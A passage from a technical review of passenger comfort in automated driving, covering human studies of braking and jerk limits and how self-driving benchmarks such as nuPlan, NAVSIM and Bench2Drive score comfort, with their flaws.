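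The scale is probably too strict for ordinary driving. When the same researchers recorded city driving in The Hague, the 99th percentile of acceleration was 2.2 m/s², so human drivers occasionally exceed the "terrible" limit. The limits also come from very short pushes. The platform could move only half a metre either way, and no push lasted longer than about 2.5 seconds, whereas a stop from 15 m/s at 1.13 m/s² takes 13 seconds. The strongest push was 2 m/s², so the "terrible" limit is just above anything participants felt.

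### Why the experiments disagree about jerk

The odd result for jerk comes partly from the shape of the pushes. A smooth push with peak acceleration *A* and peak jerk *J* lasts 2π*A*/*J* seconds. At a peak acceleration of 1 m/s², a push lasts 1.6 seconds if the peak jerk is 4 m/s³ but only 0.4 seconds if it is 15 m/s³. Participants who preferred high jerk may therefore just have preferred shorter pushes. Some said afterwards that they did, while others found the stronger kick worse. Higher jerk lowered the discomfort ratings of 12 participants and raised those of six. De Winkel and colleagues also did not test sudden steps in acceleration, which abrupt braking produces, and they do not rule out that high jerk makes discomfort worse.

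*Investigating comfort-oriented optimization of eco-driving cruising strategy* (Xue, Ballo and colleagues, 2025) found that people object to far lower jerk. It examined an energy-saving driving style in which an electric car repeatedly accelerates and coasts. Eight people rode in a simulator at the Politecnico di Milano, at 50, 80 and 130 km/h, and answered yes or no to questions such as "Do you feel annoyed by the jerk during traveling?" The researchers lowered the jerk by 0.1 m/s³ after each yes and raised it by the same amount after each no. Once a person's answers had switched four times, the researchers averaged the jerk around the last two switches to get that person's threshold.

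Over 366 trials, participants began to notice jerk at 0.34 to 0.38 m/s³ on average, depending on the speed. They found it annoying at 0.81 to 0.86 m/s³ and too uncomfortable to accept at 2.04 to 2.16 m/s³. Speed made little difference, but individual limits for unacceptable jerk ranged from 1.7 to 2.7 m/s³.

In the Delft experiment, a push with higher jerk was also shorter. In Milan, only the time taken to press or release the accelerator changed, so higher jerk brought the car to the same acceleration more abruptly, and the acceleration then continued. A braking car is usually more like the Milan case, because it has to hold its deceleration until it has lost enough speed. But the Milan experiment tested only accelerating and coasting, not braking. Each search also started at a jerk level taken from earlier work, so the close match with that work is weaker confirmation than it looks.

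Jerk limits also depend on how researchers smooth their measurements, so a limit means little unless the smoothing is stated with it. Researchers calculate jerk from an acceleration signal that is usually noisy, and smoothing the signal lowers its peaks. If a car goes from no braking to 2 m/s² within a tenth of a second, its jerk is 20 m/s³, but averaging the acceleration over one second reduces that to about 2 m/s³. De Winkel and colleagues describe a study of Swedish trains by Johan Förstberg (2000), in which 20% of passengers reported discomfort at a sideways acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and a jerk of 0.42 m/s³. With different filters, the limits were 0.52 m/s² and 1.18 m/s³.

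### The Occupant's Preference Metric

*Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (Il Bae and colleagues, 2020) proposes comfort limits that developers can program into a planner, called the Occupant's Preference Metric. It sets one limit each for speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, forward jerk and sideways jerk. The braking limit can be looser than the one for speeding up because people tolerate braking better.

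Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain the basis for each of the metric's three profiles. The strictest, for public transport, is based on when standing passengers lose their posture. The normal profile uses thresholds for seated occupants, and the aggressive profile uses the extremes of observed human driving.

For public transport, Bae, Moon and Seo limited acceleration and braking to 0.9 m/s² and jerk to 0.6 m/s³ in *Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus* (2019). The jerk limit matches the most a public transport passenger can withstand without losing balance, according to a measurement cited by Xue and colleagues. For cars, Xue and colleagues cite a jerk range of 0.3 to 0.9 m/s³ from Bae's work. They treat 0.9 m/s³ both as a reasonable comfort limit and as the level of aggressive driving.

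The three profiles measure different things, so they don't form a single scale of comfort. A passenger can be uncomfortable long before losing balance, and an aggressive driver's braking shows what the driver was willing to do, not how passengers felt about it. Tolerance also depends on posture. An older Swedish rail study, also cited by de Winkel and colleagues, found that people walking through a train tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, followed by those standing and then those sitting. The shuttle limits are therefore probably stricter than a seated robotaxi passenger needs.

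### What a limit on peaks misses

A planner can stay within every limit and still give a tiring ride. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues confined a planner to the aggressive profile, it almost never broke that profile's limits, but its acceleration or braking exceeded the normal profile's limits for about 74% of its driving time. Benchmarks that pass or fail planners on peak values would not distinguish this planner from one that approached the aggressive limits once an hour.

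Repeated jolts seem to lower people's tolerance for jerk. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study rejected jerk at about 2.1 m/s³, although an industry standard for adaptive cruise control allows 2.5 m/s³ at motorway speeds. The team suggests this is because their car jolted people repeatedly, while the standard is meant for a single braking. They did not test a single jolt for comparison, so this explanation is a guess.

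Slow oscillation is even more likely to stay within peak limits. According to de Winkel and colleagues, low-frequency motion can cause motion sickness if it goes on for long enough. Besides nausea, motion sickness can cause fatigue and make mental work harder, which matters to passengers who want to read or work. Suppose a planner keeps revising its response to a vehicle ahead, so that the car slows and speeds up again every eight seconds, with a peak acceleration of 0.5 m/s². Its speed varies by less than 5 km/h and its jerk never exceeds 0.4 m/s³. This motion satisfies the shuttle bus limits for standing passengers, but an hour of it could make some people ill.

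Many people are prone to motion sickness. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, asked 36 people how soon they feel sick as passengers when they read or use a phone. Fifteen said within one to five minutes on winding roads, and 11 said after a quarter of an hour in stop-and-go traffic. Those prone to sickness didn't rate the braking in the experiment any differently, but each drive lasted only about five minutes and ended with a stop and an interview, so sickness may not have had time to develop.

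Peak limits also don't reflect whether passengers expect the braking. De Winkel and colleagues' participants said that not knowing how the platform would move was uncomfortable in itself, even though a beep announced each push. The researchers expect a view of the road to help when it lets people anticipate the motion. Braking at a red light should therefore feel better than equally hard braking on an empty road, where passengers can see no reason for it. If so, phantom braking is worse for passengers than its deceleration suggests. The Delft experiment doesn't prove this, because no participant repeated the pushes with their eyes open.

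### When the car starts to brake

Passengers can also dislike gentle braking if it starts too soon. Horn and colleagues describe a test-track study by Scherer and colleagues (2016) in which an automated car stopped from 30 km/h at stop signs. One braking pattern, copied from human drivers, slowed the car in phases and peaked at 0.81 m/s². Participants thought it began too soon and liked it less than a steadier pattern that peaked at 1.35 m/s². Even if the car braked at the peak rate throughout, it would need 43 m and ten seconds to stop with the gentler pattern, compared with 26 m and six seconds with the harder one. Horn and colleagues point out that the patterns differed in shape as well as strength, so it is unclear which difference explains the participants' preference.

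In their own experiment, Horn and colleagues separated the two more carefully. They recorded a professional chauffeur, who eased off the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then gradually pressed the brake. They used this recording to build two braking patterns for an automated Volkswagen Golf, and added a third that resembled the braking of current driver assistance systems.

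| Pattern | First stage | Peak deceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | None | 1.0 m/s² | 0.6 m/s³ |
| Two steps, gentle | 0.5 m/s² for two seconds | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0, then 0.3 m/s³ |
| Two steps, firm | 0.5 m/s² for two seconds | 1.5 m/s² | 1.0, then 0.6 m/s³ |

The 36 participants sat in the driver's seat on a closed track in Germany, with a safety driver beside them. The car slowed for two bends, a speed limit sign and a stop sign. For each pattern, participants completed one lap while watching the road and another while playing a game on a phone. They rated every braking from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable).

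All three patterns averaged above 6 in every situation, and the differences between them fell just short of statistical significance. In the rankings, however, participants put the gentle two-step pattern first significantly more often than the firm one, though not significantly more often than the one-step pattern. In interviews, they described the gentle pattern's starting point as "well-chosen". They called the firm pattern "sporty" and "jerky", and they called it "too late" more often than the one-step pattern. Braking at 1.5 m/s² isn't hard by most standards, so people seem to notice when a car brakes later than they would like, even if the braking itself is comfortable.

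How the braking starts also seems to matter. In a simulator study by Bellem and colleagues (2018), which Horn and colleagues also summarise, the car followed a lorry and passengers disliked braking patterns with high jerk for the first two seconds. The chauffeur's technique avoids this by starting with a small change, which lets passengers anticipate the larger one.

Playing the phone game didn't significantly change participants' comfort ratings, although eye tracking showed that they looked at the road 7% of the time with the game and 72% without it. Those playing also said the braking felt less intense. Festner (2019) had found that distracted passengers were less comfortable than attentive ones when the car moved excessively. The two results are compatible if distraction reduces comfort only when braking is hard, since braking in Horn and colleagues' experiment never exceeded 1.5 m/s².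 The car also braked only for bends and signs that participants had met on practice laps, with no other traffic, so the experiment didn't test how people react when a car brakes for something they don't expect.

*Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents a standard test plan for such experiments. The plan varies the car's initial speed and the distance available for stopping, and repeats each braking event under controlled conditions. An instrumented vehicle records acceleration, jerk and braking duration. Relating these measurements of the car to comfort still requires ratings from people, such as Horn and colleagues' participants.

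### Whose driving style?

Imitation learning rests on the assumption that people want to be driven the way people drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) tested a version of this in a driving simulator by having participants rate different driving styles and say how similar each was to their own. Participants preferred the style they thought was their own over their actual style, and the two often differed.

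Most people seem to prefer a more cautious car. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites a study in which participants preferred defensive driving, and aggressive drivers preferred it even more strongly. If that holds generally, a planner that copied its passengers' own driving perfectly would brake too late and too hard for many of them. A more cautious car need not brake more, because leaving a larger gap often lets it respond to the car ahead by easing off the accelerator.

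A car could also learn from its passengers' feedback. In *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers' preferred driving styles* (2019), Kalabic, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked three people "Did you like the braking?" each time a simulated car slowed down. A yes raised the braking limit and a no lowered it, in smaller and smaller steps, until the limit settled. The researchers told participants to look for a setting that would stay comfortable over a long period, not one they could only tolerate.

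They concluded that people have individual preferences and that the method can find them. Three people are too few to show how widely preferences vary. The simulator chair could tilt, rise and vibrate but not move forwards or backwards, so participants never felt the sustained push of real braking. A setting learned this way might feel quite different in a car.

### What robotaxi riders report

Surveys reach people who have ridden in driverless cars on public roads, but few people have. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a survey from February 2026. The TBD National Center at the University of Texas surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March and found that about 7% had ridden in one. That is only about 600 riders, and fewer still have experienced a particular braking fault.

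The *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study*, from the market research company JD Power, concentrates on places where robotaxis operate. The 2026 edition covers six cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin, and surveys riders and potential users about usability, reliability and ride quality. A low score for ride quality could reflect braking, but also cornering or a rough road.

The study's 2023 edition has more direct evidence on braking. JD Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco that July, and those who thought robotaxis drove worse than humans mentioned collisions and "abrupt and unnecessary stopping". Respondents had either ridden in a robotaxi or seen one, so some of these complaints may have come from people stuck behind a stopped car. The finding shows that the public associates robotaxis with needless braking, but not how often passengers experience it. The vehicles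 have also changed a great deal since then.

Robotaxi riders are generally enthusiastic. In JD Power's 2024 results, reported in *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles*, 76% of riders were confident about fully automated vehicles, compared with 20% of the general public who had not ridden in one. At the same price, 77% of riders would choose a robotaxi over a ride with a human driver. JD Power attributes the difference in confidence to the experience of riding. But people who already trusted the technology were probably more likely to try it, and those who hated their first ride have little reason to take another. Surveying the same people before and after their first ride would help separate these effects.

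A survey can show that riders are satisfied overall, but not which deceleration bothered them, because they don't know the rate and may remember only the worst stop. An experiment matches each rating to a measured motion, but it has a few dozen volunteers at most, and the rides put nobody in danger. A robotaxi company could combine the two methods by asking passengers about a particular stop just after it happened and matching their answers to the car's log.

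### How far the limits disagree

De Winkel and colleagues also cite a 1976 review of public transport research, in which Hoberock put the acceptable range of steady acceleration at 1.08 to 1.47 m/s² and judged jerk above 2.94 m/s³ unlikely to be acceptable.

| Source | Situation | Acceleration or braking (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Winkel and colleagues | Seated, eyes closed, short backward pushes | 1.13 "so-so"; above 2.02 "terrible" | No limit found up to 15 |
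| Xue and colleagues | Seated, repeated accelerating and coasting | Not tested | About 0.8 annoying; 2.1 unacceptable |
| Horn and colleagues | Seated, real car, expected braking | 1.5 still comfortable | 1.0 still comfortable |
| Bae, Moon and Seo | Public transport | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hoberock | Public transport | 1.08 to 1.47 | 2.94 |
| Förstberg | Trains, sideways, 20% uncomfortable | 0.84 | 0.42 |

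Most limits for acceptable acceleration and braking fall between 0.8 and 1.5 m/s², less than a factor of two apart. The jerk limits range from 0.42 to 2.94 m/s³, a factor of seven, even without the Delft result. Much of that spread comes from differences in posture, repetition and smoothing, so averaging the limits would not produce a better one.

The disagreement about deceleration is smaller than the one about jerk, but it matters more for an ordinary stop. From 15 m/s, a car needs 125 m to stop at 0.9 m/s² and 75 m at 1.5 m/s², a difference of 50 m. Building up to 1.5 m/s² at 0.6 m/s³ instead of 2.94 m/s³ adds only about 15 m.

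Jerk limits matter far more in an emergency. At 2.94 m/s³, the loosest limit in the table, a car takes 2.7 seconds to reach a deceleration of 8 m/s². Starting from 15 m/s, it travels about 31 m in that time and is still moving. If it braked at 8 m/s² from the start, it would stop in 14 m.

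## How benchmarks score comfort beside safety

Researchers compare planners on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of driving scenes with a formula for scoring each drive. Like a training reward, the formula sets the penalty for a jolt. Some planners now choose their trajectories by predicting this score, so the formula's weights affect how they brake.

### Terms that multiply and terms that add

Most current benchmarks take their comfort limits from nuPlan (2023), which the self-driving company Motional built from 1,300 hours of human driving in four cities. In its tests, a planner controls the car in a recorded scene for up to 15 seconds and replans ten times a second. These tests are closed-loop because each plan moves the car and changes the planner's next input, whereas an open-loop test only compares a plan with a recording.

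The nuPlan score is a weighted average of some terms, multiplied by the others. The multipliers reduce the score to zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, leaves the road, drives more than 6 m against the traffic within a second, or covers less than a fifth of the distance the human driver covered. Hitting a single traffic cone halves the score. A planner can make up for a poor mark on one of the averaged terms with good marks on the rest.

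Two later scores have the same structure. The NAVSIM benchmark uses the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), and its successor, NAVSIM v2, uses the Extended PDMS (EPDMS).

| | nuPlan | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the score | At-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, minimum progress | At-fault collisions, staying on the road | At-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, traffic lights |
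| Averaged, with weights | Time to collision 5, progress 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 | Time to collision 5, progress 5, comfort 2 | Time to collision 5, progress 5, lane keeping 2, history comfort 2, extended comfort 2 |
| Share for comfort | 2/16 | 2/12 | 4/16 |
| What the planner drives | Up to 15 seconds, with replanning | One four-second plan | Four-second plans in two stages |

In nuPlan, a drive is comfortable if it stays within all of these limits from start to finish:

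- braking of 4.05 m/s² and forward acceleration of 2.40 m/s²
- sideways acceleration of 4.89 m/s²
- jerk of 4.13 m/s³ along the car's direction of travel and 8.37 m/s³ overall
- a turning rate (yaw rate) of 0.95 radians per second, changing by no more than 1.93 radians per second squared.

The designers derived these limits from recordings of expert drivers, not from passengers' ratings. The braking limit is twice the deceleration above which participants in de Winkel and colleagues' study called a push "terrible". A car travelling at 15 m/s can brake to a stop in 28 m and the ride still counts as comfortable.

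### A harsh stop, a needless one and a crash

NAVSIM tests planners that work from camera and lidar data. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, explain that the planner produces one plan and a simulated controller follows it for four seconds, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

PDMS = (no at-fault collision) × (stayed on the road) × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

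A plan scores either 0 or 1 for time to collision and either 0 or 1 for comfort. It scores 1 for time to collision if the car's time to collision stays above 0.9 seconds. For progress, it scores anywhere from 0 to 1, based on the distance covered compared with what a rule-based reference planner could safely have covered.

| Plan | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
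| Stops harshly, otherwise perfect | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Slows smoothly but needlessly, keeps 70% of progress | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 10.5/12 = 0.875 |
| Brakes harshly for nothing, keeps 70% of progress | 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 8.5/12 = 0.71 |
| Drives smoothly into another car | – | – | – | 0 |

Failing comfort lowers the score as much as losing 40% of progress, so slowing needlessly scores higher than stopping harshly if it loses less progress than that. Whether it should score higher depends on whether the harsh stop was necessary, which the formula does not measure.

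PDMS penalises a collision far less heavily, relative to unnecessary braking, than the ratio of 1,000 to 1 used earlier to illustrate the braking threshold. A collision lowers the score by the full 1 point, a needless slowing by 0.125 and a harsh stop by 0.167, so one collision counts as much as eight needless slowings or six harsh stops. If slowing down always scores 0.875 and carrying on scores 1 unless the car crashes, a planner that maximises its expected PDMS should carry on until the risk of a collision exceeds 12.5%, a threshold no developer would accept on a road.

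A harsh stop can fail the time-to-collision term as well as the comfort term. If a car brakes at a constant deceleration *a* and stops a distance *s* behind a stationary lorry, its time to collision falls to a minimum of √(2*s*/*a*) while braking. At 8 m/s², the car has to stop at least 3.2 m short to keep that minimum above 0.9 seconds. If it stops 2 m short, it fails both terms and scores 5/12, or 0.42. PDMS therefore penalises late, hard stops behind real obstacles quite heavily. It penalises hard braking on an empty road less because there is nothing ahead to collide with.

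PDMS also lacks nuPlan's minimum for progress, which would give a score of zero to a car that stayed still while the human driver moved on. Under PDMS, a car that starts at rest and stays there for four seconds gets full marks for time to collision and comfort, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58.

### History comfort and extended comfort

A smooth plan can still jolt the passengers if it doesn't continue the car's existing motion or if the next plan contradicts it. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues built NAVSIM v2 with a test for each of these problems in place of the single comfort term. The details are in their *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

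*History comfort* adds the last 1.5 seconds of the human driver's motion to the start of the four-second plan and applies nuPlan's limits to the whole sequence. Suppose the human was braking at 3 m/s² and the plan holds a constant speed. The plan alone contains no acceleration, but the joined sequence includes the release of the brake. If the release takes half a second, the jerk is 6 m/s³ and the plan fails.

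*Extended comfort* compares each plan with the one before it over the period that both cover. For acceleration, it computes

difference = √(average of (new acceleration − old acceleration)²)

and does the same for jerk, yaw rate and yaw acceleration. The limits are 0.7 m/s², 0.5 m/s³, 0.1 rad/s and 0.1 rad/s², and exceeding any of them fails the test.

These limits are tight. If the old plan held a steady speed and the new one brakes at 2 m/s² for a fraction *f* of the shared period, the difference in acceleration is 2√*f*, which exceeds 0.7 once the braking lasts for more than 12% of the period. Easing off at 0.6 m/s² throughout would pass the acceleration limit. Extended comfort therefore detects planners whose plans keep changing from one half-second to the next, which the original comfort term could not do. But a planner also fails if it starts braking because a pedestrian has just stepped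 out, since the calculation does not separate needless changes of plan from responses to new information.

An otherwise perfect plan that fails both comfort terms loses 4/16 of its score and gets 0.75. NAVSIM v2 tests the planner in two stages. The first uses real recorded images. The second uses synthetic images of the same scene four seconds later, from several positions around where the human driver had reached. The positions nearest the end of the planner's first plan count most. The benchmark multiplies the two stage scores, so a planner that fails both comfort terms throughout gets at most 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

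### Failures shared with the human driver

NAVSIM v2 gives the planner full marks for any term on which the human driver scored zero in the same scene. Cao and colleagues give two examples. In one, a lorry hid a traffic light that the dataset wrongly recorded as red, so the human appeared to run it. In the other, the human took a narrow turn close to a parked car, which was safe but brought the time to collision below the limit.

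Because of the filter, a planner can brake much harder than the human did without losing marks for comfort. If the human braked at 4.2 m/s² and failed history comfort, a planner that brakes at 9 m/s² in that scene still gets full marks on that metric. Hard braking was probably justified there, but 9 m/s² might not have been. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures because human driving is not always a gold standard for safety.

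The filter does little for a planner that copies a cautious human, because progress is scored on a sliding scale and a driver who slows down a little for good reason scores perhaps 0.8, not zero. *DriveCritic* (2025) examined low-scoring scenes and found that human drivers had lost progress points for slowing appropriately. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists the human driver's PDMS as 94.8 out of 100, with 87.5 for progress and at least 99.9 for everything else. Progress therefore accounts for nearly all of the shortfall, and a planner can outscore the human by slowing down less.

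Implementations of the filter also differ. The formula in Cao and colleagues' paper applies it to every term. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics*, the documentation for an open-source driving system, exempts extended comfort because that term compares the planner only with itself. For a time, the official NAVSIM v2 code did not filter out human errors. According to *Driving on Registers*, several planners gained about three points out of 100 when the maintainers fixed this, so scores from before and after the fix are not comparable.

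### What the formulas leave out

All three scores treat comfort as pass or fail. Braking at 4.1 m/s² loses as many marks as braking at 9 m/s², while braking at 4.0 m/s² loses none. One breach fails the whole scene, so later breaches in that scene lose no more comfort marks. A graded penalty would reward a planner for reducing its braking from 9 to 5 m/s², a difference that passengers and following drivers would notice.

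The collision rules make needless braking look safer than it is. nuPlan counts a collision as at fault if the car hits something stationary, hits a moving road user with its front bumper, or collides sideways while not fully in one lane. It does not count a collision as at fault if another vehicle hits the car from behind or while the car is stationary. NAVSIM uses nearly the same rule. Time to collision also excludes vehicles behind the car, so neither safety term accounts for the driver behind.

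This rule is reasonable because most of the simulated traffic does not react to the tested car, as Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Suppose a car following 15 m behind replays its recorded speed of 15 m/s. If the planner brakes at a gentle 2 m/s² where the human did not, the replayed car hits it after 3.9 seconds. Counting such collisions against the planner would penalise almost any caution beyond the human's. But ignoring them all lets a planner slam on the brakes in front of a close follower without any extra penalty. Hiratsuka and colleagues encountered this problem in the AlpaSim challenge, a contest where a similar rule rewarded extra braking.

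In NAVSIM v2 and one of nuPlan's modes, simulated vehicles respond to the planner's car, so a vehicle behind it can brake instead of driving through it. But the benchmarks' scores don't measure how hard that vehicle had to brake. A benchmark could add a term for the deceleration that the planner forces on the vehicle behind, which would show the danger of needless braking even when there is no collision.

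Recorded traffic can also make a planner brake hard for reasons that would not arise on a road. Dauner and colleagues point out that the planner is shown only the road users that were visible to the human driver during the recording. If it drives further than the human did, a vehicle may suddenly appear right in front of it.

Short scenes make it hard to see how often a car brakes. Suppose a planner brakes harshly for no reason once every ten minutes. If these events are evenly spread, one nuPlan scene in 40 contains one. Failing comfort loses 2/16 of that scene's points, which lowers the average by only 0.3 points out of 100, plus a little for lost progress. A passenger on a half-hour ride would feel the harsh braking three times. A four-second plan also covers only half a cycle when a car slows and speeds up every eight seconds, a motion that can make passengers sick.

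### Full marks for almost everyone

The original comfort term no longer distinguishes between planners. *Driving on Registers* compiled PDMS results, most of them from 2025, in which nearly every planner scores between 99 and 100 for comfort and the lowest score is 95.6. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) omits the comfort column from its table because all eight of its planners scored at least 99.9.

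High comfort scores don't show that planners have learned to drive smoothly. Dauner and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores its sensors and drives straight ahead at its current speed. It scored 100 for comfort, slightly more than the human driver's 99.9, because it never brakes. On a selection of difficult scenes, its PDMS was 22.4. A network has few chances to exceed such loose limits in a single four-second plan. nuPlan's longer closed-loop scenes leave a little more room for failure. On these, Dauner and colleagues report a comfort score of 95 for their planner PDM-Hybrid and 99 for a replay of the human's drive.

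Extended comfort spreads planners much further apart. Cao and colleagues give the scores of 11 planners on the public NAVSIM v2 leaderboard in March 2026, including these five:

| Planner | EPDMS | History comfort, stage 1 | Extended comfort, stages 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 11.4 | 97.1 | 60.4, 61.9 |
| Latent TransFuser (learned, cameras only) | 25.1 | 97.5 | 79.1, 75.9 |
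| SimScale (learned, with simulated data) | 53.2 | 95.5 | 28.4, 43.2 |
| DrivoR (learned, with simulated data) | 54.5 | 97.5 | 70.2, 44.7 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 56.6 | 87.7 | 36.0, 29.7 |

History comfort is nearly saturated too. Ten of the 11 planners score between 95.5 and 97.7 in the first stage. The exception is PDM-Closed, at 87.7, but *Driving on Registers* reports 97.7 for it, so the lower score may be an error or come from a different version of the code.

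Across the 11 planners, those with higher overall scores (EPDMS) tend to have less consistent plans. The rank correlation between EPDMS and first-stage extended comfort, which measures that consistency, is about −0.6. PDM-Closed shows one way this can happen. According to Dauner and colleagues, it generates 15 candidate trajectories, scores each with a formula close to nuPlan's own and picks the one with the highest score. If that trajectory would collide within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop instead. A small change in the scene can give a different candidate the highest score, which changes the car's speed profile.

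Results for a single design show the same pattern. *Driving on Registers* reports that adding 134,000 simulated examples to DrivoR's training raised its EPDMS from 48.3 to 54.6, while its second-stage extended comfort fell from 76.2 to 44.7. The overall score can rise despite this drop because extended comfort has a small weight. Raising it from 28 to 79, nearly the whole range on the leaderboard, adds only about six points to the second-stage weighted average.

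The extended comfort score may partly reflect the simulator, however. The constant-velocity baseline always plans to hold its speed and direction, yet it fails in four scenes out of ten, presumably because the simulated controller takes a moment to bring the car from its current motion onto each new plan. *DriveCritic* found that human drivers also fall short on extended comfort, even though successive human "plans" should be overlapping parts of the same recorded drive. A difference of a few points between planners is therefore weak evidence that one gives a more comfortable ride.

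The leaderboard also shows that slow driving can be an advantage. In the first stage, the four highest-scoring learned planners covered between 67% and 80% of the reference planner's distance. Latent TransFuser covered 84% but had only about half their overall score. Losing a quarter of the progress lowers a stage's score by less than eight points, whereas leaving the road or causing a collision reduces it to zero. *Driving on Registers* reports that adjusting the weights DrivoR uses to choose among trajectories made its choices shorter and less aggressive, which suited the synthetic scenes better. Some of this caution may be sensible for a planner that has to rely on cameras, since the reference planner knows exactly where everything is, but the benchmark rewards caution even when it isn't sensible.

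### What the validation of NAVSIM v2 covers

NAVSIM v2 is meant to predict how a planner would do in a full closed-loop simulation, with less computation. To test this, Cao and colleagues ran 83 rule-based and learned planners through both its two-stage test and eight-second drives in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. The two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in the closed-loop score (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for a single-stage version. The two-stage test needed 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop simulation needed 80.

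The result supports using NAVSIM v2 as a substitute for nuPlan's simulation. It doesn't validate either benchmark's comfort terms against passengers, because nobody rode in or rated any of these drives. History comfort and nuPlan's comfort term use the same limits, so the two scores could agree even if those limits were wrong. The researchers left extended comfort, the term that varies most between planners, out of the test, along with lane keeping and traffic lights, because nuPlan's closed-loop score has no equivalent terms. They state that they make no claim about performance on real roads.

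Wang and colleagues compared PDMS with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, for eight planners. The rank correlation was 0.90, both with the full PDMS formula and with comfort and time to collision removed. This doesn't mean comfort is unimportant, because a term on which every planner gets full marks cannot change a ranking, and the Bench2Drive driving score they were trying to predict has no comfort term.

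They also argue that NAVSIM scores cautious planners too highly. Their example is SafeDrive, which ranked third of the eight planners on PDMS but fifth in Bench2Drive, a drop they attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Their own data make this explanation doubtful. SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score of the eight, higher than both planners that overtook it in the ranking. And by their account, the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and doesn't deduct it from the driving score.

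### Standing still in Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive tests planners on 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator in which other road users react and the planner drives until the route ends. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Bench2Drive reports comfort separately, so a rough ride never lowers the driving score. This avoids having to set a penalty for a jolt, but a developer who cares only about the ranking can ignore comfort.

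The comfort figure is the percentage of one-second segments of the drive that stay within all of nuPlan's limits. *SimLingo* (2025) instead describes the calculation as a comparison of averages over the whole route. Counting segments is better than a single pass or fail because a jolt in a second segment lowers the score further.

The comfort score also has a serious flaw, which Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated at BMW in *Comfortably Stuck*. A stationary car breaks no limits, so every segment it spends standing still counts as comfortable. Suppose one car breaks a limit in every second of a 20-second drive, then gets stuck for 80 seconds. It scores 80% for comfort. Another car that finishes the route in 20 seconds and breaks a limit in five of them scores 75%.

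Across eight planners, the correlation between the comfort score and the time spent stationary was 0.97, so the score measured almost nothing else. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found mistakes in the sampling rate, smoothing and angular units, which together made ordinary driving fail limits that a human driver would pass. After they corrected these mistakes, a stationary car still passed. When they scored comfort per metre driven instead of per second, the correlation with stationary time fell to 0.06.

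The correction weakens the evidence that safety and comfort conflict. Under the original measure, planners with better driving scores appeared much less comfortable. Under the corrected one, that trade-off was no longer detectable among planners driving at similar speeds. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues conclude that comfort falls as planners drive faster, rather than as they drive better. But the comparison included only eight planners, so it could easily have missed a moderate conflict. Researchers continue to report the official figure, as *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) did a month later.

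Speed also makes the driving score harder to interpret. *SimLingo* reports that an earlier CARLA benchmark had no penalty for low speeds, and most planners drove very slowly because that makes it easier to react to others. Bench2Drive therefore reports an "efficiency" figure, which compares the car's speed with that of the surrounding traffic. Comfort, efficiency and the driving score need to be read together, because a car that drives very slowly can do well on comfort and the driving score.

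### Asking human raters

Whether braking was appropriate depends on what was happening on the road, so no fixed limit can determine it, but people can judge it from a recording. *WOD-E2E* (2025), from Waymo, introduced a benchmark that uses such judgements. It contains 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours, chosen for situations that arise less than 0.03% of the time. For the validation and test segments, human raters recorded their preferences among possible trajectories. A planner's "rater feedback score" depends on how closely its trajectory matches those the raters preferred, rather than the one the human driver took.

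Using raters could address two weaknesses of nuPlan's approach. Raters can prefer a hard stop when a child is in the road and mark down the same stop when the road is empty. They can also approve of several different responses to a scene, so a planner doesn't have to copy one driver's caution or haste.

But raters who look at a trajectory don't feel the ride. *DriveCritic*, which also seeks to match human judgement, left comfort out because it is subjective and hard to assess from images. Closeness between trajectories is also a poor guide to jerk. If a car brakes at 4 m/s² for a quarter of a second and then accelerates at the same rate for another quarter, it ends up only 25 cm behind where it would have been. A comparison of positions would show almost no difference, though the passengers would feel the car lurch twice. The score is also open-loop, so it cannot show whether the next plan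 would contradict the one the raters liked.

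## Training experiments: jerk penalties, hard limits and human examples

Training experiments can isolate the effect of a single change meant to improve comfort. Benchmark rankings can't, because they compare planners that differ in dozens of ways. In a training experiment, researchers train the same network several times, make one change and count the collisions and jolts. The change may be a hard limit on the planner's commands, a penalty in its reward or a different set of human examples to copy.

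### Limits the planner cannot exceed

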